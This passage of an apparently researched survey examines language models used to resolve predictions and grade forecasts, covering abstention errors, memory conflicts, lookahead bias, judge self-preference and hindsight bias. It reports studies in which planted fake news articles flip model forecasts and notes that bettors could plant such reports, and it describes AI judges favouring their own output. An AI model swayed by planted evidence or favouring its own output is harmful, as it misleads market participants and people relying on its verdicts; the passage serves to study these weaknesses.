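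The drop on the Wikipedia claims looks much like the Saturday Night Live error. The model did about as well as before on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, and nearly all the loss came from 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". It got 49 of these right with the selected evidence but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and almost all its errors with the larger collection were definite verdicts. The selected evidence often included nothing on the subject, which made it easy to abstain. Wikipedia had pages on the subject that didn't settle the claim, and the model gave a verdict anyway.

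More searching did not fix this. An agent that chose its own searches made about eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the simple system, but was not reliably more accurate. It also ended up with complete evidence for fewer of the Wikipedia claims, 85 compared with the simple system's 109. A larger model might search better.

With the selected evidence, the system also returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases, and automatic checks overturned its verdict in the other 18. One check requires proof of who said what when it finds a reporting verb. It rejected a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it misidentified "states" as a verb.

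How often a system abstains also depends heavily on the model. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence on 215 claims that had a definite answer, and the models returned between 17 and 82 "not enough information" verdicts. A resolver's abstention rate may therefore reflect the model as much as the evidence.

Systems in the latest AVeriTeC contest, in 2025, had the same difficulty with abstention. Seven teams checked 1,000 claims from 2024, using open models that had to run on a single graphics card in about a minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%, which understates how often its verdicts were right, because Akhtar and colleagues credited a correct verdict only if the system had also found more than half of the facts in the reference evidence.

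No system scored above 10% on claims labeled "not enough evidence". These claims made up only 4% of the test, so teams had little to gain from using the label, and some never used it. But the systems also gave definite verdicts on weak evidence. When human reviewers judged a system's evidence insufficient, the system had still called the claim refuted 41% of the time and supported 30%. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes the organizers' 2026 contest, which moved on to claims that combine text and images.

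### False reports

False reports can lead a resolver to a wrong "yes". In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested how easily a fake news article could mislead models that forecast from the news. They used 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. For each question, a model wrote a fake report that supported a chosen answer without stating the outcome, and the researchers placed it above four genuine passages.

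When a model's original forecast favored the other answer, the fake article reversed it 74% of the time. Fake articles changed which answer the model favored in 52% of all cases, compared with 17% for genuine articles that the researchers added in the same position, so the effect didn't come just from adding new text.

In a more realistic test, Zhang and Stadie hid the fake article in an archive of real news and let the systems search it themselves. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems that run many searches per question. These found the fake about nine times out of ten. The models were also poor at telling fake passages from genuine ones. When asked whether individual passages were fabricated, they flagged 98% of the fake ones but also 46% of the genuine ones.

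This experiment tested forecasting, so applying its results to resolution is an inference. A resolver should be safer when an event is widely covered. The archives in the experiment contained no reports of the outcome, whereas a resolver that searches after a football match will find many reports of the score. But a fake article about an obscure event might be the only report. Its author could also state that the event had happened, which the rules of the experiment didn't allow.

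Forged reports could make search results much weaker evidence. Suppose a search finds a report for 30% of obscure events that happened and a false report for 3% of those that didn't. Finding a report then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that an event happened from 30% to 81%. If forgers increase the rate of false reports to 10%, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability rises only to 56%. People who bet on prediction markets have a reason to plant such reports, and the false map of Myrnohrad has already shown that a single source can decide a contract.

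Filtering out suspicious articles can also remove genuine evidence. In Zhang and Stadie's tests on stock-market questions, a filter removed 99.7% of the fake articles but also 34% of the genuine passages. A resolver that discarded a third of the real news would miss more events that had happened, and so would wrongly answer "no" more often.

False reports can also appear without anyone deliberately forging them. *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study of the AI-generated news timelines on Polymarket's pages for 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. The timelines contained 353 links to supposed Associated Press stories that the news agency said were not real. One entry reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president, though she had never said so. Others reported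 that Josh Shapiro lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September.

Polymarket says the timelines play no role in how its markets resolve, and CJR doesn't describe any wrong verdict that they caused. But they appear on web pages that a resolver might find, with citations to trusted news organizations. A resolver can catch an invented article by opening the link, because the page doesn't exist. Other errors are harder to catch. One entry credited the Financial Times with reporting a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to a real page on a pro-Russian website, which had rewritten the newspaper's cautious report as if the deal were already done. To catch the error, a resolver would have to notice which site the page was on and then find the original article.

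## How a model's training data shapes its verdict

Training data can incline a resolver toward one verdict before it searches. In the simplest case, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Any current model was trained on years of writing about the computer chips of 2019, so it needs no search to reject Kurzweil's forecast that nanotube lattices would be the dominant material for computing by then.

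The model's training data may also end before the predicted event happened. The data then describes a world where the event hasn't happened, and nothing in it shows that this has changed.

For famous predictions, the training data also contain other people's verdicts. Kurzweil published a success rate of 86% for his own predictions, and Armstrong's volunteers found a rate about half that. A model may repeat either figure without checking any of the predictions.

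Finally, a model may share the outlook of the forecaster it is grading. This is most likely when the forecaster is also a language model trained on much the same text, since both may find the same events plausible and read vague words such as "commonly" in the same way. Although better search can correct a model's outdated memory, it can't correct a shared reading of such words.

### A conjecture that fell after the training cutoff

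Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that "AI will overturn a central conjecture of complexity theory by the end of 2026". Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. One of its standard problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers relied on it in many proofs that other problems are hard.

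In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Suppose a resolver grades the prediction in December 2026, using a model with a training cutoff in early 2026. The model's training data describe the hypothesis as unproved but widely believed, so from memory alone it would probably answer "no". A more careful model would abstain, because the deadline falls after its cutoff.

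Given Fortnow's post and the proofs, the model should answer "yes", but it still has to interpret the word "central". It could answer "no" if it counted only the P versus NP problem as central, because that problem remains open. That would be a disagreement about meaning rather than a factual error.

The model could also find the reports and disbelieve them with some reason, since people often announce solutions to famous problems and most of the announcements are wrong. Suppose the model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone has refuted the hypothesis. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence it finds.

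| What the resolver finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the hypothesis has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from after its cutoff | 1 | 0.1% |
| A news report that it distrusts | 20 | 2% |
| A news report that it trusts | 1,000 | 50% |
| A computer-checked proof and simpler proofs by specialists | 100,000 | 99% |

The resolver answers "no" if it stops searching after finding a report it treats as unreliable. More reports would help little if they all repeat the same announcement. The resolver needs evidence that would be very hard to produce if the claim were false, and for a mathematical result that means a checked proof.

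The starting probability is also out of date. Famous conjectures were rarely settled before 2026, and a model trained before the recent wave of AI results has no data on how much faster they have been settled since. If the starting probability were 1 in 50, the distrusted report would raise it to 29%.

Old documents can make this worse, because a search for the hypothesis returns many years of papers that describe it as open, and these can outnumber the reports from October. The older papers can't show what happened that month, just as forecasts from 2023 couldn't show where the S&P 500 stood in 2025.

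The personal blog post *the model is the stale one* describes how two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, were asked whether some software documentation was still current. Both wrongly corrected a line listing the Opus releases that worked with a fast mode. The line was right because someone had updated it after the models were trained. The two corrections also contradicted each other.

### How often memory beats the documents

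Researchers study this conflict by giving a model text that contradicts what it remembers and checking whether its answer follows the text or its memory. The results vary widely, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile several of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and the answer followed memory 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and the models followed the text 96% of the time. A third study used 50 to 100 passages, and the answer followed memory less than 3.6% of the time.

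The paper attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, a resolver that reads only a search snippet is more likely to rely on outdated training data than one that opens the full article. The experiments used older models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Models can make the opposite mistake, following a passage when they should rely on memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a more recent test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted what it had learned. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that required using a passage with tasks that required relying on memory. Every model did worse at using a passage that contradicted its memory. Contradictory passages also lowered accuracy on the memory tasks, though less plausible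 ones were easier to ignore. Telling a resolver which source to use therefore won't fully remove the other source's influence.

It is also hard to predict which remembered facts a model will keep relying on when a document contradicts them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when they are unsure. That would make a model more likely to misjudge the complexity-theory prediction, since textbooks on the subject present the hypothesis as open. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that a fact's popularity was not the best predictor of whether new text would change a model's answer. It distinguishes facts that never change from those that change over time or are disputed, and resolvers mostly deal with the last two kinds.

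*MillStone* (2025) summarizes a study of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, in which models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that fitted their memory. Larger models also favored whatever came later in the text. A resolver could guard against this order effect by judging the same documents in two orders and abstaining if the verdict changes.

Engineers can't simply switch off a model's memory of its training data. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, seem to rely on memory and others on the supplied text. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between memory and text changes slightly.

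If resolvers trusted their memories more, the fake articles in Zhang and Stadie's experiment would mislead them less, but the October reports about complexity theory would also help them less. As a rough rule, a resolver should trust a reliable document from after its training cutoff over its memory on anything that could have changed. It should search again when a document contradicts a strong memory of an older event.

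### Lookahead propensity

To find out whether memory influenced a verdict, researchers need to know what the model has memorized. Economists have developed a way to measure this because they often ask models to forecast share prices from old headlines, and a forecast is partly recall if the model learned in training how the price later moved.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked the model Llama-3.3-70B about a company's shares on a particular day. They supplied the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, but no headline. The model had to answer from memory with "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a model outputs a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researchers read off the probabilities of these three. The lookahead propensity (LAP) is

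LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For example, Kodak shares rose about 318% on 29 July 2020, after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

The full test covered 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model gave a direction with near certainty for about 23% of them and almost always answered "unknown" for another 42%. Its official cutoff was December 2023, and on 7,806 queries about 2024, LAP never exceeded 0.0001.

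A model can remember an outcome without using that memory when it forecasts, so Gao and colleagues added a second test. They fitted this equation, where the forecast is the model's reading of the headline as good, neutral or bad news:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

If the model used only the headline, its forecasts should be no better on days that it remembered, and β₃ should be zero. β₃ was positive and highly significant, which indicates that memory influenced the forecasts. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32% of its usual size. In a similar test on forecasts of company investment, the figure was about 12%.

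Another possible explanation is that days with heavy press coverage, which are easier to remember, also have more informative headlines. Gao and colleagues answer that β₃ was indistinguishable from zero in 2024. This is weaker support than it seems, because LAP was close to zero for every company that year, leaving little variation from which to estimate β₃. Their better evidence is that the directions the model recalled without any headline also predicted returns, mainly on days with high LAP.

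For resolution, a researcher could similarly ask a model whether an event happened by a given date, require "yes", "no" or "unknown" from memory, and add up the probabilities of "yes" and "no". But a prediction often sounds likely or unlikely in itself, whereas a company's name and a date reveal little about whether its shares rose. A model could answer "no" to "Did the United States attack Greenland?" because an attack sounds unlikely, without any memory of the outcome.

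Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, had five older models label 61,514 fact-checked claims without any search. When GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was right about 80% of the time for claims made after its official training cutoff and 73% for earlier ones. GPT-3.5 scored 80% and 66%. Memory of the events can't easily explain why the models did better on later claims. Some of those claims may have concerned earlier events, and OpenAI may have updated the models after their official cutoffs, but the models may also have relied on how the claims were worded.

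A version of LAP for judging whether predictions came true would therefore need a comparison group of questions about events after the model's training cutoff. If the model committed to an answer on 60% of questions about events before the cutoff and 40% of questions about later events, only the 20-point difference would suggest memory.

### HindsightBench

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested whether a date alone can change a model's answers. The test gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of US economic data, containing only figures that were public at the time, and asked for predictions about the direction of the stock market. There were 258 snapshots, from January 2005 to June 2026, and each came in four versions:

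- with its date and some background that helped to identify the period;
- with the date but without that background;
- with neither;
- with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

Jia then compared how often the model predicted a market fall for 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, and for 36 calm months. If adding the date widened the gap, the date had led the model to use information about the period from its training data.

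The date had this effect on all six models from 2026 and on four of the five from 2025. It had no detectable effect on any of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Model size didn't explain the difference. In Alibaba's Qwen series, the date widened the gap by 24 percentage points for a small 2026 model but by only 6, within the margin of error, for a 2025 model of similar size.

False dates also had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's predictions followed the false dates more than the true ones, by 49.5 percentage points. A model could therefore make pessimistic predictions from a calm month's figures because they carried a date from a crisis. The period's reputation was enough, even if the model didn't recall what the market had done that month.

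Llama 3.1 70B showed the reverse pattern. It recalled market movements up to its official cutoff, but dates did not noticeably change its predictions. A memory test alone therefore can't show whether a model uses what it recalls. The directions this model recalled also matched the real ones in only 68% of months.

Jia also measured where each model's memory ended, by asking for each month's outcome 20 times and finding the last month with more than a few definite answers. Of the seven models with official cutoffs, memory ended three to eight months before the cutoff for five, at the cutoff for one and a month after it for the other. GPT-5.5's memory ended in June 2025, although its official cutoff was December. One likely reason memory tends to end early is that people keep writing about a month for years afterward, so the training data contain less about the last few months before the cutoff.

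A resolver should therefore treat the last half-year or so before the official cutoff as poorly remembered and search for evidence. The exact figures apply only to market movements, though, and a model may remember an election but not share prices from the same month. Jia switched off web search, so the results don't show how far evidence would correct a model's memory.

Researchers could also use false dates to test how models judge vague predictions. If someone had predicted that 2020 would be "a disaster for small publishers", a model might mark the prediction correct because of the year's reputation, regardless of what happened to publishers. Researchers could give the model the same evidence with the year changed throughout and see whether the verdict changes.

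A similar test could show whether a model is repeating other people's verdicts on a famous prediction. The researchers would remove the author's name and reword the prediction without changing its meaning, then have the model grade both versions on the same evidence. If the model rejected Kurzweil's prediction that "computers will be commonly embedded in clothing" but accepted the anonymous version, his reputation would be the likely cause. The test would miss some cases, because a model may recognize a well-known idea in any wording.

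### Memory in use and memory in tests

Knowing the outcome from training data helps a model judge a past prediction. If a pundit predicted in 2015 that Britain would vote to leave the European Union, the model can accurately recall the referendum result without looking it up. This knowledge can also help it spot a fake article or choose search terms.

Memorized answers also inflate a model's score on tests of how well it weighs evidence. Suppose a resolver gets 100 questions with documents attached. It has memorized the correct answers to 70 and uses the documents to answer 60% of the other 30 correctly, so it scores 88%. On questions about events after its training cutoff, it would score 60%. Someone who took the 88% as a measure of how well it weighs evidence would trust it far too much on recent events.

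Telling the model to forget doesn't work well. Jia cites a study in which models told to act as if their knowledge ended earlier still performed very differently from models that really lacked the knowledge. Researchers could instead ask every question without documents first and keep only those the model answers with "unknown", but these would mostly be obscure questions, which are also harder to research. Kota avoids this problem by using only markets that closed after the cutoff, and the cutoffs Jia measured suggest that official cutoff dates are usually safe for this purpose.

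Another common test gives the model documents that report a false outcome, but the scores need careful interpretation. A model that rejects a fake report of the 2016 referendum because it remembers the result has behaved well as a resolver, even though it didn't follow the evidence it was given. Such documents test resolvers better on questions whose outcomes the model doesn't remember.

### Judges that resemble the forecaster

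When a model grades another model's work, similarity between the two can bias the verdict. The best-studied case is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output more highly than it deserves. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answer may really be the best. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses verdicts from uninvolved models to separate bias from justified choices.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favorably than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely ranked first. Showing the judges which model had written each answer made this bias about 8% smaller, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

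Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that more capable models were no less prone to this bias, and that capability could even make it worse.

A model's bias toward its own output can extend to the output of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that judge descriptions of images and found positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used judges that never scored their own output, so any favoritism must have come from the judge's relation to the model it scored.

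However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks that used three models as both judges and subjects, found no strong tendency for judges to favor their own model families. Its comparisons between models stayed stable under different ways of grading, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with human graders, judged alone. Safety graders apply fairly specific standards, which may leave less room for favoritism, although *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the scoring guide didn't weaken self-preference.

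In most forecasting tests, the judge never sees the forecasts, so it can't favor any of them, and the figures for self-preference don't apply directly. An outlook shared by the judge and the forecaster can still affect the scores through how the judge interprets the question.

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for 100 vague claims, and careful people would say that 60 of them came true. One forecaster reads the claims generously and gives each an 80% chance, while the other gives each 60%. A model that judges the claims by the same generous reading might mark 80 as true.

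| Forecaster | Brier score, careful people's verdicts | Brier score, model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous reader (80%) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Other forecaster (60%) | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so the model's verdicts rank the wrong forecaster first. The model's written reasoning would not reveal the problem, because every verdict would follow from an interpretation that some people accept. Precise questions make this less likely, although a judge and a forecaster could still share a false belief about the facts.

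### Training forecasters on model verdicts

The effect can build up if developers use a model's verdicts to train forecasters. Training rewards a forecaster for matching the verdicts, and so for predicting what the resolver will say. Suppose an event of a certain kind happens with probability *p*. The resolver misses a share *m* of the events that happen and wrongly confirms a share *f* of those that don't. Under a Brier or logarithmic reward, the forecaster does best by reporting

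*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If 60% of some obscure regulatory changes happen, and the resolver misses 30% of those that happen and wrongly confirms 2% of those that don't, a forecaster trained on its verdicts learns to predict about 43%. The forecaster will look well calibrated if the same resolver scores it. If developers then use the forecaster, or text it has written, to build the next resolver, the new resolver may also underestimate how often such changes happen.

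Turtel and colleagues, who trained a forecaster on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly avoided this circularity by testing it on questions from Metaculus. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, took outcomes from news articles instead of asking a model to research each one. They had DeepSeek v3 write questions from about 248,000 articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each answer had to appear word for word in the source article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked the questions and rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. After further filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained.

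Articles sometimes report an event long after it happened, so the question's date can be wrong. Chandak and colleagues checked the test questions for this error by hand, but skipped the more complex corrections for the training questions because of the cost.

A model also had to decide whether a forecaster's answer matched the one in the article, for example when only one included a person's middle name. During training, a small Qwen3 model did this for forecasters that were also Qwen3 models. A judge may favor models from its own family, but comparing a name with a reference answer leaves little room for that. The small model agreed with a judge from another company about 97% of the time, and a check by hand found both to be right in at least 95% of cases.

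Part of the reward was an adapted Brier score, which gives 1 − (*q* − 1)² for a correct answer with stated probability *q*, and −*q*² for a wrong one. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. If an error in the article or by the matching model gets that answer marked wrong, it earns −0.81.

Memory could also have affected the training. The questions covered events from January 2024 to April 2025, and Qwen3 has no official training cutoff. Jia found that a larger Qwen3 model remembered market movements up to April 2024, so training may have rewarded recall on some of the early questions. Recall couldn't have inflated the main test results, which covered May to August 2025, after Alibaba had released the model.

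Experiments on mathematics problems give some idea of how much wrong answers in training harm a model, but their results differ. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. In most settings, performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the answers wrong, and Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level and measured losses at 20–30%. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since performance close to normal can still be measurably worse.

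Wrong answers in the training data probably do more harm in forecasting than in mathematics. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces a wrong answer only if the model sometimes produces it. A model solving an equation may never produce a particular wrong number, but a forecaster on a yes-or-no question gives some probability to both answers, so every wrong verdict pushes it in the wrong direction. In the first of the two experiments, the wrong answers were also assigned to questions at random, whereas a resolver's errors may follow a pattern.

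The same paper proposes replacing suspicious answers with the one that the model in training gives most often, once its attempts begin to agree. Agreement is usually a sign of a correct solution in mathematics, but a model's forecasts may agree because they reflect the same expectation, and training on the most common forecast would then reinforce that expectation.

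## Hindsight bias in the judge

A judge has to know what happened to resolve a prediction. This does no harm when the question is precise, because the answer depends only on the outcome. If the CDC counted 2,050 measles cases and the threshold was 2,000, the answer is "yes", no matter how predictable the count looks afterwards.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as having been more predictable than it was. It can affect a judge who also has to decide what a forecaster meant by a vague prediction, how hard the prediction was, or whether the reasoning behind it was good. None of these answers should depend on how events turned out.

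### Meaning, difficulty and reasoning

A judge grading "AI will soon transform mathematics" in December 2026 has probably read about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and so would naturally assume that the author meant famous problems. If AI had made no progress on such problems but had taken over university teaching, the same judge might have assumed that the author meant teaching and still graded the prediction as true.

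A judge who chooses how to read predictions after seeing the outcomes can change an author's track record a lot. Suppose each prediction has two admissible readings, and each reading has a 40% chance of coming true, independently of the other. A judge who picks a reading in advance will mark about 40% of the predictions correct. A judge who looks at events first and picks whichever reading fits will mark about 64% correct (1 − 0.6²). A hostile judge who looks for a reading that failed will mark only about 16% correct (0.4²). A judge can be charitable without using the outcome by choosing a generous reading from the words alone, and the prediction can still fail on that reading.

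Hindsight bias also distorts difficulty ratings, because it makes events that happened seem easy to foresee and failed predictions seem far-fetched. Suppose a futurist made 40 hard predictions, of which 20 came true, and 60 easy ones, of which 40 came true. If hindsight leads the judge to rate 8 of the hard hits as easy and 5 of the easy misses as hard, the success rate on predictions rated hard drops from 50% to 32% (12 out of 37). Arb's graders also rated difficulty after learning the outcomes, which may partly explain why Heinlein did so badly on the predictions they rated hardest.

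A judge that also grades the argument behind a prediction may call it insightful if the prediction came true and careless if it didn't. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

### Experiments on people

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one of his experiments, students read a short account of the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group didn't learn how it ended. The other four groups each read that a different one of these endings had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the rest of the account.

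Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. Only one of the four endings was real, so the students can't simply have been recognizing an outcome that was obvious all along. Reading an ending also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant.

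In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the ending to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to them.

In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988), a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students thought better of the decision if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died. Both versions gave the same facts about the choice, and most of the students whom the researchers asked felt that the outcome shouldn't count.

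These students could see the 8% risk throughout, so they could show outcome bias without misjudging how predictable the death had been. The two biases can also push a pundit's grade in opposite directions. After a correct prediction, hindsight bias lowers the grade by making the prediction look easy, while outcome bias raises it by making the reasoning look good.

Outcomes do carry some information about reasoning. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, but someone grading a pundit usually doesn't know everything the pundit knew, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the pundit knew something the grader didn't. If good forecasters are right 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, one correct prediction raises the chance that a forecaster is good from 50% to only 58%.

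### Tests on language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. It used 200 scenarios about managers making decisions, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Each test had two versions, which differed in the part meant to cause the bias, and the model answered both on a scale.

In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A model that answered 60% in one version and 40% in the other would score 0.33. The 20 models also averaged 0.33 for hindsight bias, compared with 0.01 for a program that answered at random. All 20 had positive scores, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The small Llama model's low score is weak evidence that it is less biased, because it failed to choose an answer in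 a third of all the tests.

A more recent experiment gave very different results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. For a situation in which a man leaves his bicycle unlocked outside a shop, for instance, a model might estimate the chance that someone steals it. Each model made its estimates under four conditions:

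- without knowing what happened;
- after reading that the outcome had happened, with an instruction to set this aside and make a prediction from the situation alone;
- after reading that it had happened, with the same request for a prediction but no instruction to set the outcome aside;
- after reading that it had happened, with the original question simply repeated.

The second and third columns of the table show how many percentage points the estimates moved from those the model gave without knowing the outcome. The last column shows the model's average answer to the repeated question.

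| Model | Change when asked to set the outcome aside | Change without that instruction | Average answer to the repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94% |

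With the instruction, no model showed the upward shift that Fischhoff found in people. For gpt-oss-120b the average change was almost zero, though the margin of error was about three points either way. The other five gave slightly lower estimates than when they didn't know the outcome, perhaps because they overcorrected. Jhang doesn't identify a cause, and points out that the situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

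The rises of nearly 50 points without the instruction probably aren't all hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol answered the repeated question with 100%, as if the question were whether the event had happened, and it may have treated the request for a prediction in much the same way. Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of only 75% right after reading that the event had happened, so it was apparently still estimating how likely the event had been. If a resolver's prompt is "How likely was this?", one model could therefore return a difficulty rating and another something close to a verdict.

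The answer format also mattered. When Jhang asked gpt-oss-120b for five weighted estimates instead of one, its estimates rose by 6.2 points after it was given the outcome, even though it was instructed to set the outcome aside. Asking people for several estimates can improve their accuracy, but here it produced a bias that a single estimate hadn't shown.

The wording may explain more of the difference between the two studies than the age of the models, since the studies used different questions and measures. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, also showed no upward shift when asked to set the outcome aside. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models have mostly outgrown hindsight bias since 2024.

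In medical records, hindsight can make early symptoms seem to point clearly to the later diagnosis. In *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (2026), Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues examined how seeing later data affects a model's judgment. According to Jhang, they found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

These experiments are most relevant to difficulty ratings, which also require estimating how likely an event seemed beforehand. None of them required a model to interpret a vague prediction.

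### Grading Hacker News with hindsight

The best-known attempt to grade old remarks with a language model did not hide the outcomes from the model. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used GPT-5.1 to grade the discussions on the forum's front page in December 2015. The 930 calls to the model, one for each of 30 articles a day for 31 days, cost about $58, or roughly 6 cents per discussion.

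In his prompt, Karpathy asks the model to use "our benefit of hindsight". The model first summarizes the article and discussion, then describes what ended up happening. After that, it gives awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments and grades individual people from A+ to F. The model has therefore already written an account of the outcome when it decides which remarks were predictions and what they meant.

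The prompt doesn't define a prediction or explain how an A differs from a B. It also has no instructions to consider how hard a prediction was or to skip people who predicted nothing. The model seems to have filled these gaps differently for different comments. The project's ranking of commenters, *Hall of Fame*, includes a short reason for each grade, and the table shows five of them.

| Grade | What the commenter did, according to the model | What the grade seems to reward or punish |
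|---|---|---|
| A+ | Named the first big customer for reused rocket boosters | A specific prediction that came true |
| A | Gave an accurate account of American bombing tactics under General LeMay | Knowledge of history |
| A+ | Summarized what placebos can do, in a way "aligned with current consensus" | Agreement with later opinion |
| B | Correctly described the limits of a machine-learning method in 2015, which later methods overcame | Apparently, not foreseeing later progress |
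| C | Submitted the link, with "no visible prediction or strong stance" | Nothing |

Only the first of these clearly measures foresight. Agreement with later opinion is especially hard to interpret, because a consensus can be wrong, and the commenter may only have repeated what most experts already thought in 2015. The C is also a problem, because it lowers the average of someone who made no predictions in that discussion.

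Other grades show how easily outcomes affect the assessment of advice. One commenter got an A for an analysis of website security but lost some credit for recommending two certificate providers that "were later distrusted". The stated reason doesn't address whether anyone could have foreseen this in 2015. Another comment got an A+ partly for predicting that AES, a widely used encryption standard, would stay secure for decades. The explanation includes the caveat that this had held up "so far". A stricter judge would have abstained, because only ten years had passed. All these examples come from highly ranked commenters, so they don't show how common each kind of grade was.

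Some of the people graded were surprised by what the model had counted. On Hacker News, one wrote that he had tried not to make predictions, "by design", and another found that one of his A+ grades was for a discussion in which he had written about one sentence. Readers also disagreed about whether the method rewarded boldness. One worried that comments like "the sun will rise tomorrow" would rank highest, while another had looked at a few discussions and thought the top comments were usually bold. Separate difficulty ratings would have helped settle this.

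Karpathy decided to automate the grading after trying one discussion by hand in ChatGPT and finding its analysis better and more detailed than his own. His post reports no comparison with human graders. The grades may still help find interesting old comments, which was one of his aims, but they are weak evidence that one commenter had better foresight than another, partly because eleven of the top 17 commenters had six grades or fewer.

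### Asking a model to forget

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is to tell the judge to ignore the outcome. Jhang's results suggest this may work, but a study of a related problem shows how it can fail. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models could ignore a person's race and gender. They varied these details in 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

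They also gave the model a version of each decision without this information, to see how it answered when it really was blind. They then measured how far its other answers were from the blind one, using the log-odds of "yes". A gap of 1 means that the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model was asked to do | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
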